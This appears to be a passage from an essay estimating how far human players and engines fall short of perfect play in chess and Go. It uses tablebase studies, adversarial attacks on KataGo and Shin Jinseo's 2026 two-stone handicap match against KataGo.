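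The difference comes from the opponents each program is designed to face. According to a post in the computer chess forum thread *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, the queen-odds version learned to play against a bot that imitates a human master. Versions that give smaller odds use a bot that imitates a grandmaster. Stockfish plays roughly as if its opponent will find the best reply, which is a poor assumption when it needs the opponent to make mistakes.

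These Leela programs approximate the opponent-aware player, and they do worse when their assumptions about the opponent are wrong. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes blitz games in which a version of Leela started without a rook against human players. The same version's performance rating rose with the strength of the opposition, reaching 2417 against nine titled players. The program assumes that its opponent is strong enough to score 50% at those odds, so if the opening goes badly it often allows an early draw by repetition. Weaker players accept the draw, while stronger ones play on and give it a chance to win.

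### How Go's scores help

The definition of perfect play matters less in Go if "perfect" means never losing a point. A wasted opening move in chess may still draw, so the random player can make it. In Go such a move loses about 13 points, and a player who chooses at random among point-perfect moves would never make it. That player also never gives back points the opponent has lost. Go's rules already provide a scale for ranking results, whereas Gévay and Danner had to invent one to rank the draws in nine men's morris.

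Two point-perfect players could still beat the same human by different amounts. Two moves may keep the same score, but one may settle the position while the other starts a complicated fight in which a human is likely to lose more points. Under Chinese rules, the final margin also usually changes in steps of two points, so some small inaccuracies don't affect it. But a point-perfect player could not drift into a bad position, as the random chess player can.

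The problem returns if "perfect" only means never losing a won game. A player who is 20.5 points ahead can then give away 20 points and still be perfect. As White in a handicap game, such a player would start from a lost position, so they would see every move as equally bad and might choose at random.

A program that maximizes its chance of beating a fallible opponent wouldn't play randomly when behind, but it might give away points when comfortably ahead, as AlphaGo did. An estimate of the gap in points or stones therefore only makes sense for a player that tries to maximize its score.

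### Perfect play in a game with rare random moves

Another way to choose among correct moves is to work out the best strategy for a modified version of chess, then use it in ordinary chess. In the modified version, each intended move has a tiny probability ε of being replaced by a random legal move.

This separates drawn positions that the random player treats alike. Suppose the opponent has 30 legal moves. If 29 of them lose, an accident is almost certain to be fatal, but if only six lose, the opponent will probably survive. If ε is small enough that two accidents in one game are very unlikely, and best play leads to a draw, then

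expected score ≈ ½ + ½ε × (opponent's total risk − own total risk)

A player's total risk is the share of legal moves that lose, added up over every position where it is that player's turn. The best strategy therefore keeps the opponent's total risk high and the player's own low.

The strategy is still perfect in ordinary chess if ε is small. If ε is one in 100,000 and each side makes 100 moves, an accident happens in about one game in 500. The expected gain from accidents is then far too small to justify giving up a certain draw.

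Game theorists call the same idea the "trembling hand". They assume that players make every possible mistake with some small probability, and study how the best strategies change as that probability approaches zero. In *Equilibrium Refinement for the Age of Machines*, Farina and Sandholm (2021) studied a one-sided version in which only the opponent makes mistakes. In tests on standard benchmark games and a poker endgame, the resulting strategies tended to score better against imperfect opponents than ordinary equilibrium strategies, which only guarantee the best result against perfect opponents.

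cosmobobak expects the same in chess. The strategy for the game with accidents would probably do better against Stockfish than plain perfect play, and a one-sided version would do better still. If only the opponent has accidents, one's own total risk drops out of the formula, so there is no reason to avoid a position that is dangerous for both sides.

The result depends on how one introduces the mistakes. Farina and Sandholm give a small game in which a natural-looking rule, assigning the same minimum probability to every sequence of moves, leads a player to choose a clearly inferior move half the time. *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* (2026) discusses another game where one of the standard trembling-hand definitions still allows senseless play. A stricter definition, which makes serious mistakes much rarer than minor ones, rules out such play.

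The stricter definition wouldn't help much in chess, because every move that turns a draw into a loss gives up the same half point. Leaving a queen to be captured counts about the same as a subtle endgame error that no engine can detect, although Stockfish is far more likely to make the endgame error.

Random accidents are a poor model of how engines go wrong. When one player captures a queen, 29 of the opponent's 30 replies may lose, but even a beginner will usually find the recapture. Under the formula, that position counts as much as one in which the only saving move takes an enormous search to find. A player who followed it might spend the game making captures, checks and simple threats that Stockfish would answer correctly every time. To pose harder problems, the player would need a model of the mistakes Stockfish makes, and would then already be partly opponent-aware.

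## How far players and programs fall short where perfect play is known

Counting mistakes, rather than inferring them from ratings, requires knowing the result of each move under perfect play. Tablebases give this result for chess positions with few pieces left, and solvers give it for a few small games and some Go endgames. Tests against these results cover only a small part of chess and Go, but they don't rely on an engine's estimates.

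### People in solved chess endings

Regan's method treats an engine's evaluations as the truth. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) instead used a six-piece tablebase and counted a move as a blunder only if it worsened the result the player could force. The study took 24.6 million positions from about 200 million online amateur games and another 880,000 from a million tournament games between leading players. All had six pieces or fewer and were not already lost for the player to move.

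Some positions are much more dangerous than others. Anderson and colleagues measured the danger by β, the share of legal moves that are blunders, which is also how often a random mover would blunder. They then supposed that a real player is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder, so that

blunder rate = β / (c − (c − 1)β)

The best fit was a c of about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the tournament players. The fitted curves give these rates:

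| Share of legal moves that are blunders | Amateurs | Tournament players |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 90% | 37.5% | 8.3% |

The share of possible moves that were blunders (β) affected the blunder rate more than skill did. Among amateurs, raising β by 0.2 increased the blunder rate by more than an extra 600 rating points reduced it. Players rated 2700 blundered more often in positions where 90% of the moves were blunders than players rated 1200 did in positions where 30% were. The two groups' ratings come from different pools, and the amateurs with timing data mostly had three minutes for the whole game. In a few common positions, stronger amateurs blundered more often than weaker ones.

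A grandmaster's error rate therefore depends heavily on the positions the opponent steers the game into. On the fitted curve, a grandmaster would blunder about eight times as often against a perfect player who could keep reaching positions where 90% of moves lose as against one who reached positions where 50% do. The blunder rate also fell more slowly at high ratings, which is another reason to distrust a straight-line extrapolation to zero error.

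Counting blunders leaves out how long a player takes to win. In the late 1970s the programmer Ken Thompson had a complete table for queen against rook, an ending that textbooks treated as a routine win. The American grandmaster Walter Browne played the side with the queen against Thompson's computer, starting from a position that can be won in 31 moves with perfect play. After 45 moves, Browne saw that he couldn't finish within the 50 that the rules allow. He studied the ending, tried again from another position, and captured the rook on the fiftieth move.

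Browne struggled because the computer always chose the defence that lasted longest, and many of its moves looked unnatural to people who had learned the ending from books. The position had only four pieces, yet a grandmaster needed preparation to win it in time. This shows how incomplete expert knowledge was, but it is weak evidence about rating points, because few games reach queen against rook.

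### The checkers champion

The best human players compare more favorably in checkers. By the usual count, Marion Tinsley lost only seven games between 1950 and his death in 1995, two of them to Chinook, the program Jonathan Schaeffer's team developed. In their 1992 match, Tinsley won four games, lost two and drew 33, a score of 52.6%, which corresponds to a lead of about 18 Elo points.

Schaeffer's 2007 proof showed that checkers is a draw when both sides play perfectly, and Tinsley almost always did at least that well. Even if a perfect player had beaten him in one game in five and drawn the rest, the gap would have been only about 70 rating points. He probably made more losing mistakes than his losses show, because his opponents must have missed some of them.

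A human champion can come close to perfect results in a game that experts can nearly always draw. But Tinsley's record in checkers is weak evidence that today's chess champions are almost perfect. Checkers has only about 5×10^20 positions, far fewer than chess, and Tinsley could still beat the best program of his day, while Carlsen would almost never win or draw a game against Stockfish.

### Chess engines against tablebases

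Martin Müller's group at the University of Alberta has run most of the direct tests on programs. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) tested Leela Chess Zero on every position where some legal move would change the result, in three endings with three pieces and six with four. They used version 0.27 with two neural networks, one the strongest of its series in May 2021 and the other from early in training.

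Haque (2021) gives the counts for larger searches. The table adds up the six four-piece endings, about 20.6 million positions in all:

| Playouts per move | Mistakes, early network | Mistakes, strong network | Positions per mistake, strong network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,061,880 | 47,581 | 434 |
| 400 | 171,936 | 714 | 28,900 |
| 800 | 115,659 | 249 | 82,900 |
| 1,600 | 79,991 | 89 | 231,800 |

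Training and search both greatly reduced Leela's mistakes. With the strong network and 400 playouts, Leela made no mistakes in the three-piece endings. The mistakes that remained with four pieces were in positions where the outcome was many moves away. In one of them, two king moves win and a third only draws, and Leela chose the drawing move until it had run about 12,000 playouts. Tournament engines search far more than that, so they would probably avoid most of the 89 remaining mistakes.

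These are rates over all legal positions, including many that no game would reach, so they can't be compared directly with the human rates above. Harder endings also produced more errors. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, a 2024 talk by Haque, Husna and colleagues, describes a test on 830,716 positions with king, queen and rook against king and queen. Holding draws was much harder than converting wins, though even a small search removed every mistake in positions where the outcome was less than 35 plies away.

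Stockfish's network also makes many mistakes without search. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, ran Stockfish 15.1 at a setting of 2850, far below its full strength. Without search, it gave away the draw in 9.6% of drawn queen-against-rook positions, while Leela did so in 4.6%. Some of Stockfish's errors were in positions that most club players would win. In 87% of the positions where it threw away a win with a queen and rook against a lone pawn, the pawn was under attack.

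All of these engines are several years old. A newer kind of test lets Stockfish play a copy of itself that can look up the tablebases. If Stockfish often went wrong in late endings, the copy with the tables should gain a lot of points:

| Version | Tables | Time per side | Games | Elo gained from the tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 10, in development | Six pieces | Short | – | About 20 |
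| Stockfish 10, in development | Six pieces | Longer | 25,892 | 10.6 ± 2.3 |
| Stockfish 15 | Six pieces | – | – | 2.7 |
| Stockfish 17.1 | Six pieces | 10 seconds | 50,000 | 1.3 ± 1.5 |
| Unnamed version, 2025 | Probably seven pieces | 60 seconds | 38,184 | 1.8 ± 1.5 |

The two oldest results come from Jouni (2020), *Stockfish github has nice syzygy test*, and the version 15 figure comes from the Chess Programming Wiki. The version 17.1 figure comes from Jouni (2025), *Brand-new Stockfish tablebase test*. The last row comes from Jouni's *7 piece tablebase gain for Stockfish*, where another poster insisted that the tables covered only six pieces. Jouni is probably right that they covered seven, because the test kept them in 8.5 terabytes of memory and the six-piece set takes up about 149 gigabytes.

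Perfect knowledge of late endings is now worth only one or two Elo points to Stockfish, at least against itself. Jörg Oster, another poster, wondered whether the lopsided openings had decided most of the games before any ending arose. They can't have decided all of them, since 45% of the 50,000 games were drawn. But the copy of Stockfish with the endgame tables didn't steer toward endings that Stockfish plays badly, as a perfect player might.

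Engines can also find the winning move without evaluating the position as won. ChessBase's *Cooks and finds with 8-piece tablebases* gives an eight-piece position with a single winning move for Black. A strong engine with six-piece tablebases found the move within a minute on a laptop, but rated Black as only slightly better. An engine deciding 20 moves earlier whether to aim for that position might well have chosen a different line.

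### Programs that people thought were nearly perfect

In 2002, Romein and Bal solved awari, a board game in which players sow seeds from pit to pit, and compared two of its top programs, Marvin and Softwari, with the complete database. The programs had chosen correct moves only 82% and 87% of the time, according to *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025), although people had assumed that the top programs were almost perfect. Similar impressions of KataGo may also be wrong, but the awari programs of 2000 were much more primitive.

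Programs that learn from self-play also fall short of perfect play. For *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (July 2026), Kong, Ram and Yu used AlphaZero's method to train small programs on Connect Four and Chomp, and checked every move with exact solvers. In Chomp, players take turns picking a square on a grid, which removes it along with everything below it and to its right. The player who has to take the top-left square loses.

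Square Chomp boards have a simple winning strategy. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner, which leaves two equal arms, and then copies every move the opponent makes. In the games that Kong and colleagues print, the program had learned this on both square boards. On boards one column wider, where copying doesn't work, it did much worse:

| Game | Correct moves in full games | Correct moves from random positions | Games without a mistake |
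|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9×10 | 61% | 50% | 0 of 60 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | 47% | 40% | 0 of 60 |
| Connect Four | 79% | 59% | 0 of 60 |

In Chomp, the first mistake always came on the first move. In Connect Four, the solver counted a slower win as a mistake, so some of the mistakes didn't change the result.

The opponent failed to exploit many of the mistakes. In 117 of the 814 Connect Four positions that were lost for the player to move, according to the solver, that player went on to win. This is direct evidence that a program's games against itself are a weak way to judge it. It also affects training, because the program learns from these wins that a lost position is good.

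When Kong and colleagues added the solver's answers to the training, the program played all 60 games of 10×11 Chomp perfectly. But it found a correct move in only 29 of 35 random positions on the same board. It had learned to play perfectly in the positions its own games reached and was still unreliable in others.

None of these results gives an error rate for KataGo or Leela. Kong and colleagues warn against generalizing to other games. They also trained on only 7,000 games of Chomp and 14,000 of Connect Four, whereas the leading programs have learned from many millions. But leading programs can have the same difficulty. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) shows chess positions where Leela struggles to find the winning move because the result depends on parity, meaning whether an odd or even number of moves remains.

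### KataGo against exact answers in Go

Go has no tablebases because stones mostly stay on the board, so the game doesn't shrink as it goes on. But some endgames split into regions that can't affect each other. A solver can work out each region exactly and combine the answers, even when the full solution is more than 60 moves long.

Husna and Müller used 22 Go endgame problems from a 1994 book by the mathematicians Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. White wins each by half a point with perfect play, and usually has only one or two winning moves. The researchers adjusted the positions so that a solver could handle them. With a strong network and 100 playouts, KataGo found a winning move in 77% of the adjusted problems.

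More search didn't reliably help KataGo. When Husna and Müller increased its playouts from 100 to 102,400, its success rate rose and then fell. In one problem, White can win only with a move on the edge of the board, but after more than 200,000 playouts KataGo was still switching between three losing moves. It estimated White's chance of winning at about a third, when it should have been 100%. Husna and Müller found that KataGo hasn't learned the relative values of some long, narrow regions, and that it tends to prefer a simple capture over a move worth slightly more.

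In games played from 120 easier endgame positions, where White again wins by half a point, the solver won all 120 as White and KataGo won 109. In his talk, Müller treats such results as clear evidence that these programs are not close to perfect. That is fair if perfect means always getting the right result, but the loss in points is tiny. A slip of one or two points is enough to lose a game by half a point, so 11 losses in 120 games may mean an average loss of only 0.1 to 0.2 points per game. Nate Morse's estimate for KataGo includes losses of up to 14 points per game.

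KataGo found a mistake in human experts' analysis of 7×7 Go. With perfect play under Japanese rules, Black wins by 8 points, according to KataGo Opening Books' *7x7 Highlights and Discoveries* (2021). Analysts who tried to solve the game, including professionals, had agreed for decades that the margin was 9, because they missed a cut by White on move 12. The cut looks like a wasted stone but prepares another move that wouldn't otherwise work. Under Chinese rules, the margin is still 9.

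The researchers behind one 2011 program had published most of the key moves, but they analysed only Chinese rules and didn't notice what the moves meant for Japanese ones. KataGo's result isn't a proof. Its normal analysis was wrong about some of the lines, and the program that builds the opening book later corrected these errors by searching deeper. In one position the book rates 12 moves as equally good, so a perfect player would often choose a different move from KataGo's first choice without gaining anything.

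The one-point error on a board with 49 intersections, made after years of study and with no clock, can't be scaled up to estimate errors on a board with 361. It was in the best joint analysis of one opening, while a player in a real game makes over a hundred decisions alone and under time pressure. Still, it suggests that people would miss some points in the opening of a full-sized game however long they studied it.

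### Weaknesses that an opponent can look for

KataGo has also lost badly to programs that aren't good at Go. In 2022 Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program only to beat a fixed version of KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*). During training, the program could query KataGo's network to see how it would respond. It learned to exploit a flaw in how KataGo evaluates groups that form a ring. The program lets KataGo surround a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until it can no longer be saved.

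The attacker won 97% of its games against a 2022 KataGo network using 4,096 playouts a move, and Wang and colleagues report that it could still win when KataGo used ten million. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the attack and used it to beat several top programs without a computer's help. The attack doesn't work on human players because they easily see the danger.

KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested whether this had worked and tried two defences of their own. One put KataGo through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a new weakness and KataGo then trained against it. The other used a different type of neural network from KataGo's.

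| Defence | Attack | KataGo's playouts per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Extra positions, December 2023 network | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Extra positions, May 2024 network | Ring attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
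| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |

Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at 64 playouts, so KataGo was far above human strength in all of these games. The defended versions did well against attacks they had trained on. For example, KataGo's retrained networks stopped losing to the original attacker. But a new attacker could usually beat the defended versions with a slightly different ring. Training the new attacker in the last row took less than 5% of the computing power used to train the program it beat. Ring attacks also beat the new type of network.

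The gift attack uses another weakness. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, as if it could take one back, but the superko rule forbids the recapture. One of the attacker's dead groups then comes back to life. This attack works less well when KataGo searches more.

The newest network in those tests is from May 2024, and Morse thinks retraining has fixed only the most obvious weaknesses. A current network may well resist every known attack, but several earlier networks also did until someone trained a new attacker against them.

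### Losing little on average, and a lot on purpose

Suppose a program loses 8 points in an ordinary game, and another 100 whenever a type of position arises that it badly misjudges. If that happens by chance once in 10,000 games, the program loses 8.01 points on average. Against an opponent who can bring about such a position in every game, it loses an average of 108. Self-play rarely corrects this sort of weakness, because a position that almost never occurs contributes almost nothing to training.

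Both averages are correct. The first applies to a perfect player who hasn't studied the program, and the second to an opponent-aware one.

The ordinary average of the program's losses is the right one for estimating the headroom of human players. The calculation in points takes the handicap that makes a game between the program and a human fair, then adds the program's losses in games against people, who mostly don't try to build rings. Shin Jinseo doesn't share KataGo's weakness, so it would make no sense to add 100 points to his distance from perfect play because of it. An opponent-aware player might find weaknesses in Shin's play too, but we can't learn their size from experiments on KataGo.

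The attacks still weaken Morse's case that KataGo's ordinary losses are small, which rests partly on KataGo's close games with other strong programs. According to Tseng and colleagues, different Go programs shared the ring weakness, yet none had exposed it by playing the others, even though it could lose a program the whole game. Smaller shared mistakes, worth two or three points in common positions, would be much harder to notice.

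### From late positions to whole games

A mistake rate per move can be turned into an Elo gap. Suppose an engine has to hold a drawn chess position for 60 moves against a perfect player, and every move has the same chance of losing the draw:

| Moves that lose the draw | Games drawn | Gap to perfect play |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 94% | 20 points |
| 1 in 100 | 55% | 170 points |
| 8 in 100 | 0.7% | About 990 points |

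To be 1,000 points below perfect play, the engine would have to turn a draw into a loss on about one move in twelve. Stockfish's network made this mistake slightly more often than that in drawn endings with queen against rook, but only without search. Leela's error rate in the same drawn positions fell from 2% to 0.03% with 400 playouts and to about 0.001% with 1,600.

Middlegames are probably unlike these endings. If they were similar, the best engines would be within a few points of perfect play. Search worked so well in the endings because it could usually reach the outcome, and the remaining mistakes were in positions where it couldn't. In the five-piece test, Leela stopped making mistakes when checkmate was within 35 plies, but from the opening, checkmate is normally much further away. A perfect player could also steer toward positions where most moves lose, so the engine's error rate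 wouldn't stay constant. An average rate of 8% still seems implausibly high for an engine that varies its play, though the endgame tests alone can't rule it out.

Most errors in the Go endgame problems lose only a point or two, because few regions of the board are still undecided. A wrong choice of direction in the opening or a misread fight in the middlegame can lose ten times as much, and no solver can yet check either on a full-sized board. KataGo could therefore lose a fraction of a point in the endgame and still be 5 or 20 points short of perfect play over a whole game.

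## What the two-stone match of July 2026 showed

In July 2026 Shin Jinseo received a two-stone handicap against KataGo and won their three-game match in Seoul 2–1. A handicap match covers whole games, while tests in solved positions cover only small parts of Go. However, the match compares a human with a program instead of with perfect play.

### The games and the conditions

이데일리's *'인간 최강' 신진서 9단, 2점 깔고 바둑 AI와 대결…과연 이길까?* (2026) lists a workbook publisher as sponsor, the Hankyung Media Group as host and the Korea Baduk Association as organizer. *2점 깔고 도전합니다”... 신진서 9단이 ‘3억+제네시스’ 걸고 AI 카타고와 벌이는 세기의 대결* (이, 2026) gives the stakes as 300 million won and a Genesis car, and bills the match as the first of its kind with two stones. Lee Sedol had also taken two stones from HanDol in 2019, but he gave White 7.5 points of komi. Shin Jinseo gave KataGo only half a point, so his head start was 7 points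 larger than Lee's.

| Game | Date | Moves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | 245 | Shin resigned |
| 2 | 19 July | 290 | Shin won by 4.5 points |
| 3 | 21 July | 221 | Shin won by 11.5 points |

Korean newspapers reported the first game in *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026), the second in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026), and the third in *신진서, 바둑 AI 카타고 꺾고 역전승…'2승 1패'* (강, 2026). According to 천, Shin was the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, even with two stones. One of the researchers behind the ring attack had already beaten several top programs without a handicap, so PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* overstates the result when it calls Shin the first human to defeat KataGo. Shin didn't use that kind of trick, as Nate Morse told Lantz.

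Shin had five hours for each game, followed by 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking, according to the Yangcheng Evening News's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). The second game lasted about 4 hours and 50 minutes, so Shin never used up his five hours. KataGo made about 145 moves in that game, so it had at most about 48 minutes to calculate.

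The hardware is less certain, but people discussing the match online thought KataGo ran on three or four Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics cards. One commenter estimated that it could run more than 100,000 playouts in 20 seconds. Even a tenth of that would be far above the 64 playouts at which Tseng and colleagues consider KataGo superhuman. KataGo may have lost some points because of the short time limit, but it was still strong.

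It is also unclear whether KataGo was set up for a handicap game. Its developers trained a setting for this by having two copies play each other, one with more playouts. The stronger copy learns which aggressive moves a weaker opponent can't answer. When a user enters a two-stone handicap, KataGo estimates how many extra playouts would make the game fair and plays as if it had them.

Morse, who was a commentator and not an organizer, told Lantz that some of these features were turned down for the match, and he expects the organizers to turn them on next year. But one move made him doubt his own account. On move 3 of the first game, KataGo approached a corner from three spaces away, which looked so strange that Morse thought the handicap setting must be on. KataGo's search is slightly random, so it could have chosen the move without the setting, but he considers that astoundingly unlikely.

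### What the margins measure

Morse puts Shin's head start at 18 to 18.5 points, while the Yangcheng Evening News gives about 17. A reviewer of the online course *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (Efimenko, 2026) got 19 from a Go program. The usual value of two stones, 19.5 points, also comes to 19 after subtracting the half point of komi.

If the two-stone handicap was worth 18.5 points, Shin lost 14 of those points in the second game and 7 in the third. He presumably lost more than 18.5 in the first, but we can't tell how many more because the game ended in resignation. Valuing the handicap at 17 points would lower these figures by 1.5, and valuing it at 19 would raise them by 0.5.

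These figures are Shin's losses minus KataGo's. A net loss of 14 points could mean that Shin lost 14 and KataGo none, or that Shin lost 24 and KataGo 10. Shin's net loss averaged about 0.10 points per move in the second game and 0.06 in the third. Morse thought none of Shin's moves in the third game could be called a mistake, and that he lost the 7 points through small losses, most of them deliberate.

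The median of the three results is 14 points, which doesn't depend on how badly the first game went. If that were typical, the fair head start for Shin under these conditions would be a little more than one full move, about halfway between a one-stone and a two-stone handicap.

Live in the Future's *The World's Most AI-Like Go Player Just Beat AI* does nearly the same subtraction and gets gaps of more than 18, 13.5 and 7 points. It concludes that the gap depends on style, because Shin fought in the first game and avoided fighting in the others. Three games are too few to establish this, though it may be true. Shin could also have improved as he got used to the opponent, or had a bad first day. Live in the Future says that a proper test would take about 30 games.

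### How Shin kept his lead

Shin's trouble in the first game began with the strange third move. Morse told Lantz that Shin took it as a sign that KataGo would choose moves to exploit him instead of the best ones, so he played too defensively. When KataGo forced him to be more active, he overcompensated by starting a fight in the centre, which he lost. Afterwards, he regretted the quality of the game and hoped only to reach an endgame in the next two.

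In the second game, Shin chose the "flying knife", the most famous of the very long joseki (worked-out corner sequences), with variations that can run to more than 50 moves. Professionals still make mistakes in it against each other, but Shin had memorized the correct moves by studying with KataGo. KataGo could not take that memorization into account. According to Morse, the program evaluated the corner as a difficult fight in which a weaker player would probably go wrong, but Shin played it perfectly.

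A long sequence also uses up part of the board while Black is still ahead, which leaves KataGo less room to catch up. If Shin normally loses 0.1 points a move more than KataGo but plays 25 moves from memory without losing any, he loses 2.5 fewer points than usual. The difference is probably larger in a complicated corner, where he could easily make a large mistake.

KataGo attacked in the middle of the second game, and Shin told reporters afterwards that for a while he had thought he was losing. He calmed himself down and found the right move. Morse says nobody had survived a fight like this against KataGo before. People who ran the program at home with more time found different moves for White, which suggests that the 20-second limit mattered here.

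The third game was quieter. Seoul Shinmun's *AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’* (2026) credits the win to a strategy of taking territory and avoiding fights. Shin did attack at move 80, but in a limited way. He said the game went as he had imagined.

Commentators disagree about why avoiding fights worked. Live in the Future argues that a program's calculation is decisive in a fight, while quiet positions depend on judgment, where humans are closer to the program's level. Morse considers Shin the better calculator in all three games and says KataGo's main advantage is in judging positions.

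The size of the possible mistakes may be a better explanation. A player who misjudges a quiet position might lose a fraction of a point, while one who misreads a fight can lose 20 points at once. A player who starts 18.5 points ahead can stay ahead after many small losses, but not after one that large. This would be true whichever player calculates better.

Fighting a program is also psychologically harder than fighting a human. The Yangcheng Evening News points out that when a program starts a fight or leaves a weak group undefended, a human opponent assumes that it has already calculated the consequences. A human who did the same might be bluffing or mistaken, so the opponent would be more willing to test it.

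### Why an even game would be different

Live in the Future quotes Shin as saying, "It is impossible to beat AI on even terms at this point." A calculation based on the third game suggests that he could almost play KataGo without a handicap, because the first move would be worth about 7 points if Black gave no komi, and Shin gave back that amount. Morse did this calculation for Lantz but called the result absurd and said he didn't believe it.

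A player with a large lead makes different choices from one in an even game. Suppose Black is 15 points ahead and can either start a fight, with a 10% risk of losing 20 points, or avoid it and definitely lose 3. Fighting loses only 2 points on average, but Black should avoid it, because that keeps a 12-point lead without risking it in the fight. In an even game, losing 3 points would probably decide the result, so Black would have to fight.

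Shin therefore gave back some of his points for safety, and he might have kept them if he had only wanted the largest margin. This makes the 7 and 14 points look too high as measures of his skill. But in an even game he would have no lead to give up, and would have to accept the kind of fight that he lost on the first day. This second effect is probably larger, given how rarely professionals win even games against top programs.

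KataGo also played as if its opponent were its equal. When it was behind, it chose the moves that would lose the fewest points against good replies, even if a riskier move would have been harder for a human to answer. Shin said after the match that KataGo's weakness was that it wouldn't take unlikely gambles to turn a game around. But unlike AlphaGo, KataGo tries to win by more points, so its margins mean more than AlphaGo's did.

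The handicap setting is supposed to make KataGo take more risks of this kind. Morse thinks it would have made the fight in the second game harder for Shin, possibly hard enough for KataGo to win. He also thinks the margin in the third game was large partly because the setting wasn't used. He says that when professionals beat FineArt with two stones, they normally win by half a point or 1.5 points, and hardly ever by more than 3.5.

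The ban on thinking during Shin's time may have mattered too. If KataGo had calculated throughout the second game, it would have had about 290 minutes instead of 48, which is 2.6 doublings. Vargo's tests suggest a gain of 0.3 stones per doubling, so the extra time would be worth about 10 points. The real gain would probably be much smaller, because those tests mostly used far fewer playouts, and extra search helps more at low playout counts. KataGo would also have spent some of the time on replies that Shin didn't play.

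### Whether the gap, the player or the conditions explain the result

Many people were surprised that Shin won, because FineArt wins about 90% of its fast two-stone games against professionals. If Shin had had a 10% chance in each game, he would have won at least two of three about 3% of the time, so his chance under the match conditions was probably higher. Three games are too few to show how much higher, since the usual 95% confidence interval for his chance of winning each game is 9% to 99%.

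The margins of the three games don't narrow the estimate much. If Shin would have lost the first game by 6.5 points had he played on, he gave up 25 points in that game, and the average for the three games is about 15 points, with a 95% interval from roughly −7 to 38. At the bottom of that range Shin would be stronger than KataGo, which nobody believes, and at the top he would need more than three stones.

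One explanation is that Shin is unusually strong. A 2022 Korean Baduk League study, cited in Live in the Future, found that he chose KataGo's recommended move 37.5% of the time, compared with 28.5% for the average professional. This match rate shows how closely he has studied the program, but not how many points he loses when he plays a different move. Live in the Future also puts his rating 157 Elo points above Lee Sedol's in 2016. At 366 Elo points per stone, the figure from AlphaGo's games, that is only about 0.4 stones, or 6 points on the board. Ratings from different years also may not be comparable.

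Shin's strength probably explains only part of the result, because other top players don't do much better than average professionals against FineArt. The slower pace seems to make a larger difference. Li Qincheng and Lee Sedol had already won two of three slow handicap games between them, with a smaller head start, and with Shin's match humans have won four of six. If the chance of winning each game were 10%, four or more wins would occur in only about one in 800 sets of six games. The programs and players differed, and HanDol's blunder decided one of the games, but the contrast with the fast games is hard to attribute to luck.

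According to Efimenko, the organizers intended the two stones and Shin's time advantage to give both sides a roughly equal chance. A 2–1 result is about what one would expect if they judged this correctly.

The match is good evidence that the gap is smaller than the fast games suggested, at least when a leading professional has hours to think and has prepared a strategy for a program that doesn't play risky moves. It is much weaker evidence about KataGo at its best. If KataGo had used its handicap setting and been allowed to compute during Shin's turns, two stones might not have been enough for him.

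### The planned rematch

Hong Beom-jun, the chief executive of the co-sponsor, announced that the match would return next year and that the organizers were working to make it fairer, according to Live in the Future. Morse heard at the US Go Congress that the organizers hoped to hold a match every year against the top-ranked human. He told Lantz that Shin might take two stones again, with KataGo computing during Shin's turns and its handicap setting on. If Shin won that match, the next step might be a game with no handicap stones and no komi, with KataGo's settings lowered again.

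If the organizers change both settings at once and Shin loses, nobody will know which change mattered more. Playing some games with only one setting changed would separate the two effects, though measuring either would take far more than three games.

The reviewer who valued the two-stone start at 19 points would rather give Shin 19 points of komi than the stones. Shin would then have the same lead on an empty board. The organizers could also adjust the head start by a point or two after each game until Shin and KataGo won about equally often.

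## How the gap limits the handicap that can be overcome

The points a player loses through mistakes limit the handicap that any opponent can overcome. Whether Shin Jinseo starts with two handicap stones or 19 points of komi, KataGo or even a perfect player could win back his lead only through the points he loses.

### The limit in Go

Suppose Black is the weaker player and starts H points ahead, meaning that Black would win by H if both sides played perfectly. Adding up both players' point losses, as in the estimate of how far professionals are from perfect play, gives

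White's margin = −H + Black's total point loss − White's total point loss

A point loss can't be negative, because no move improves on the best score its player could already force. White therefore can't win unless Black loses more than H points. If White also loses points, Black has to lose that many more.

Here is an invented game in which Black starts 19 points ahead:

| Stage of the game | Points lost | Value for White |
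|---|---|---|
| Start | – | −19 |
| Black makes many small slips | 9 | −10 |
| White starts an unsound fight | 4 | −14 |
| Black misreads the fight | 16 | +2 |
| White plays too safely at the end | 1 | +1 |

Black lost 25 points and White lost 5, so White wins by −19 + 25 − 5 = 1 point. Starting the fight was a mistake, but White would probably have lost the game without it.

### Why a perfect player might overcome less

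The formula leaves open how many points Black will lose, which depends on how White plays. These invented averages are for one human against three opponents:

| Opponent | Human's losses | Opponent's losses | Fair handicap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect player who keeps the game simple | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Opponent-aware player | 45 | 8 | 37 |
| Reckless player | 50 | 35 | 15 |

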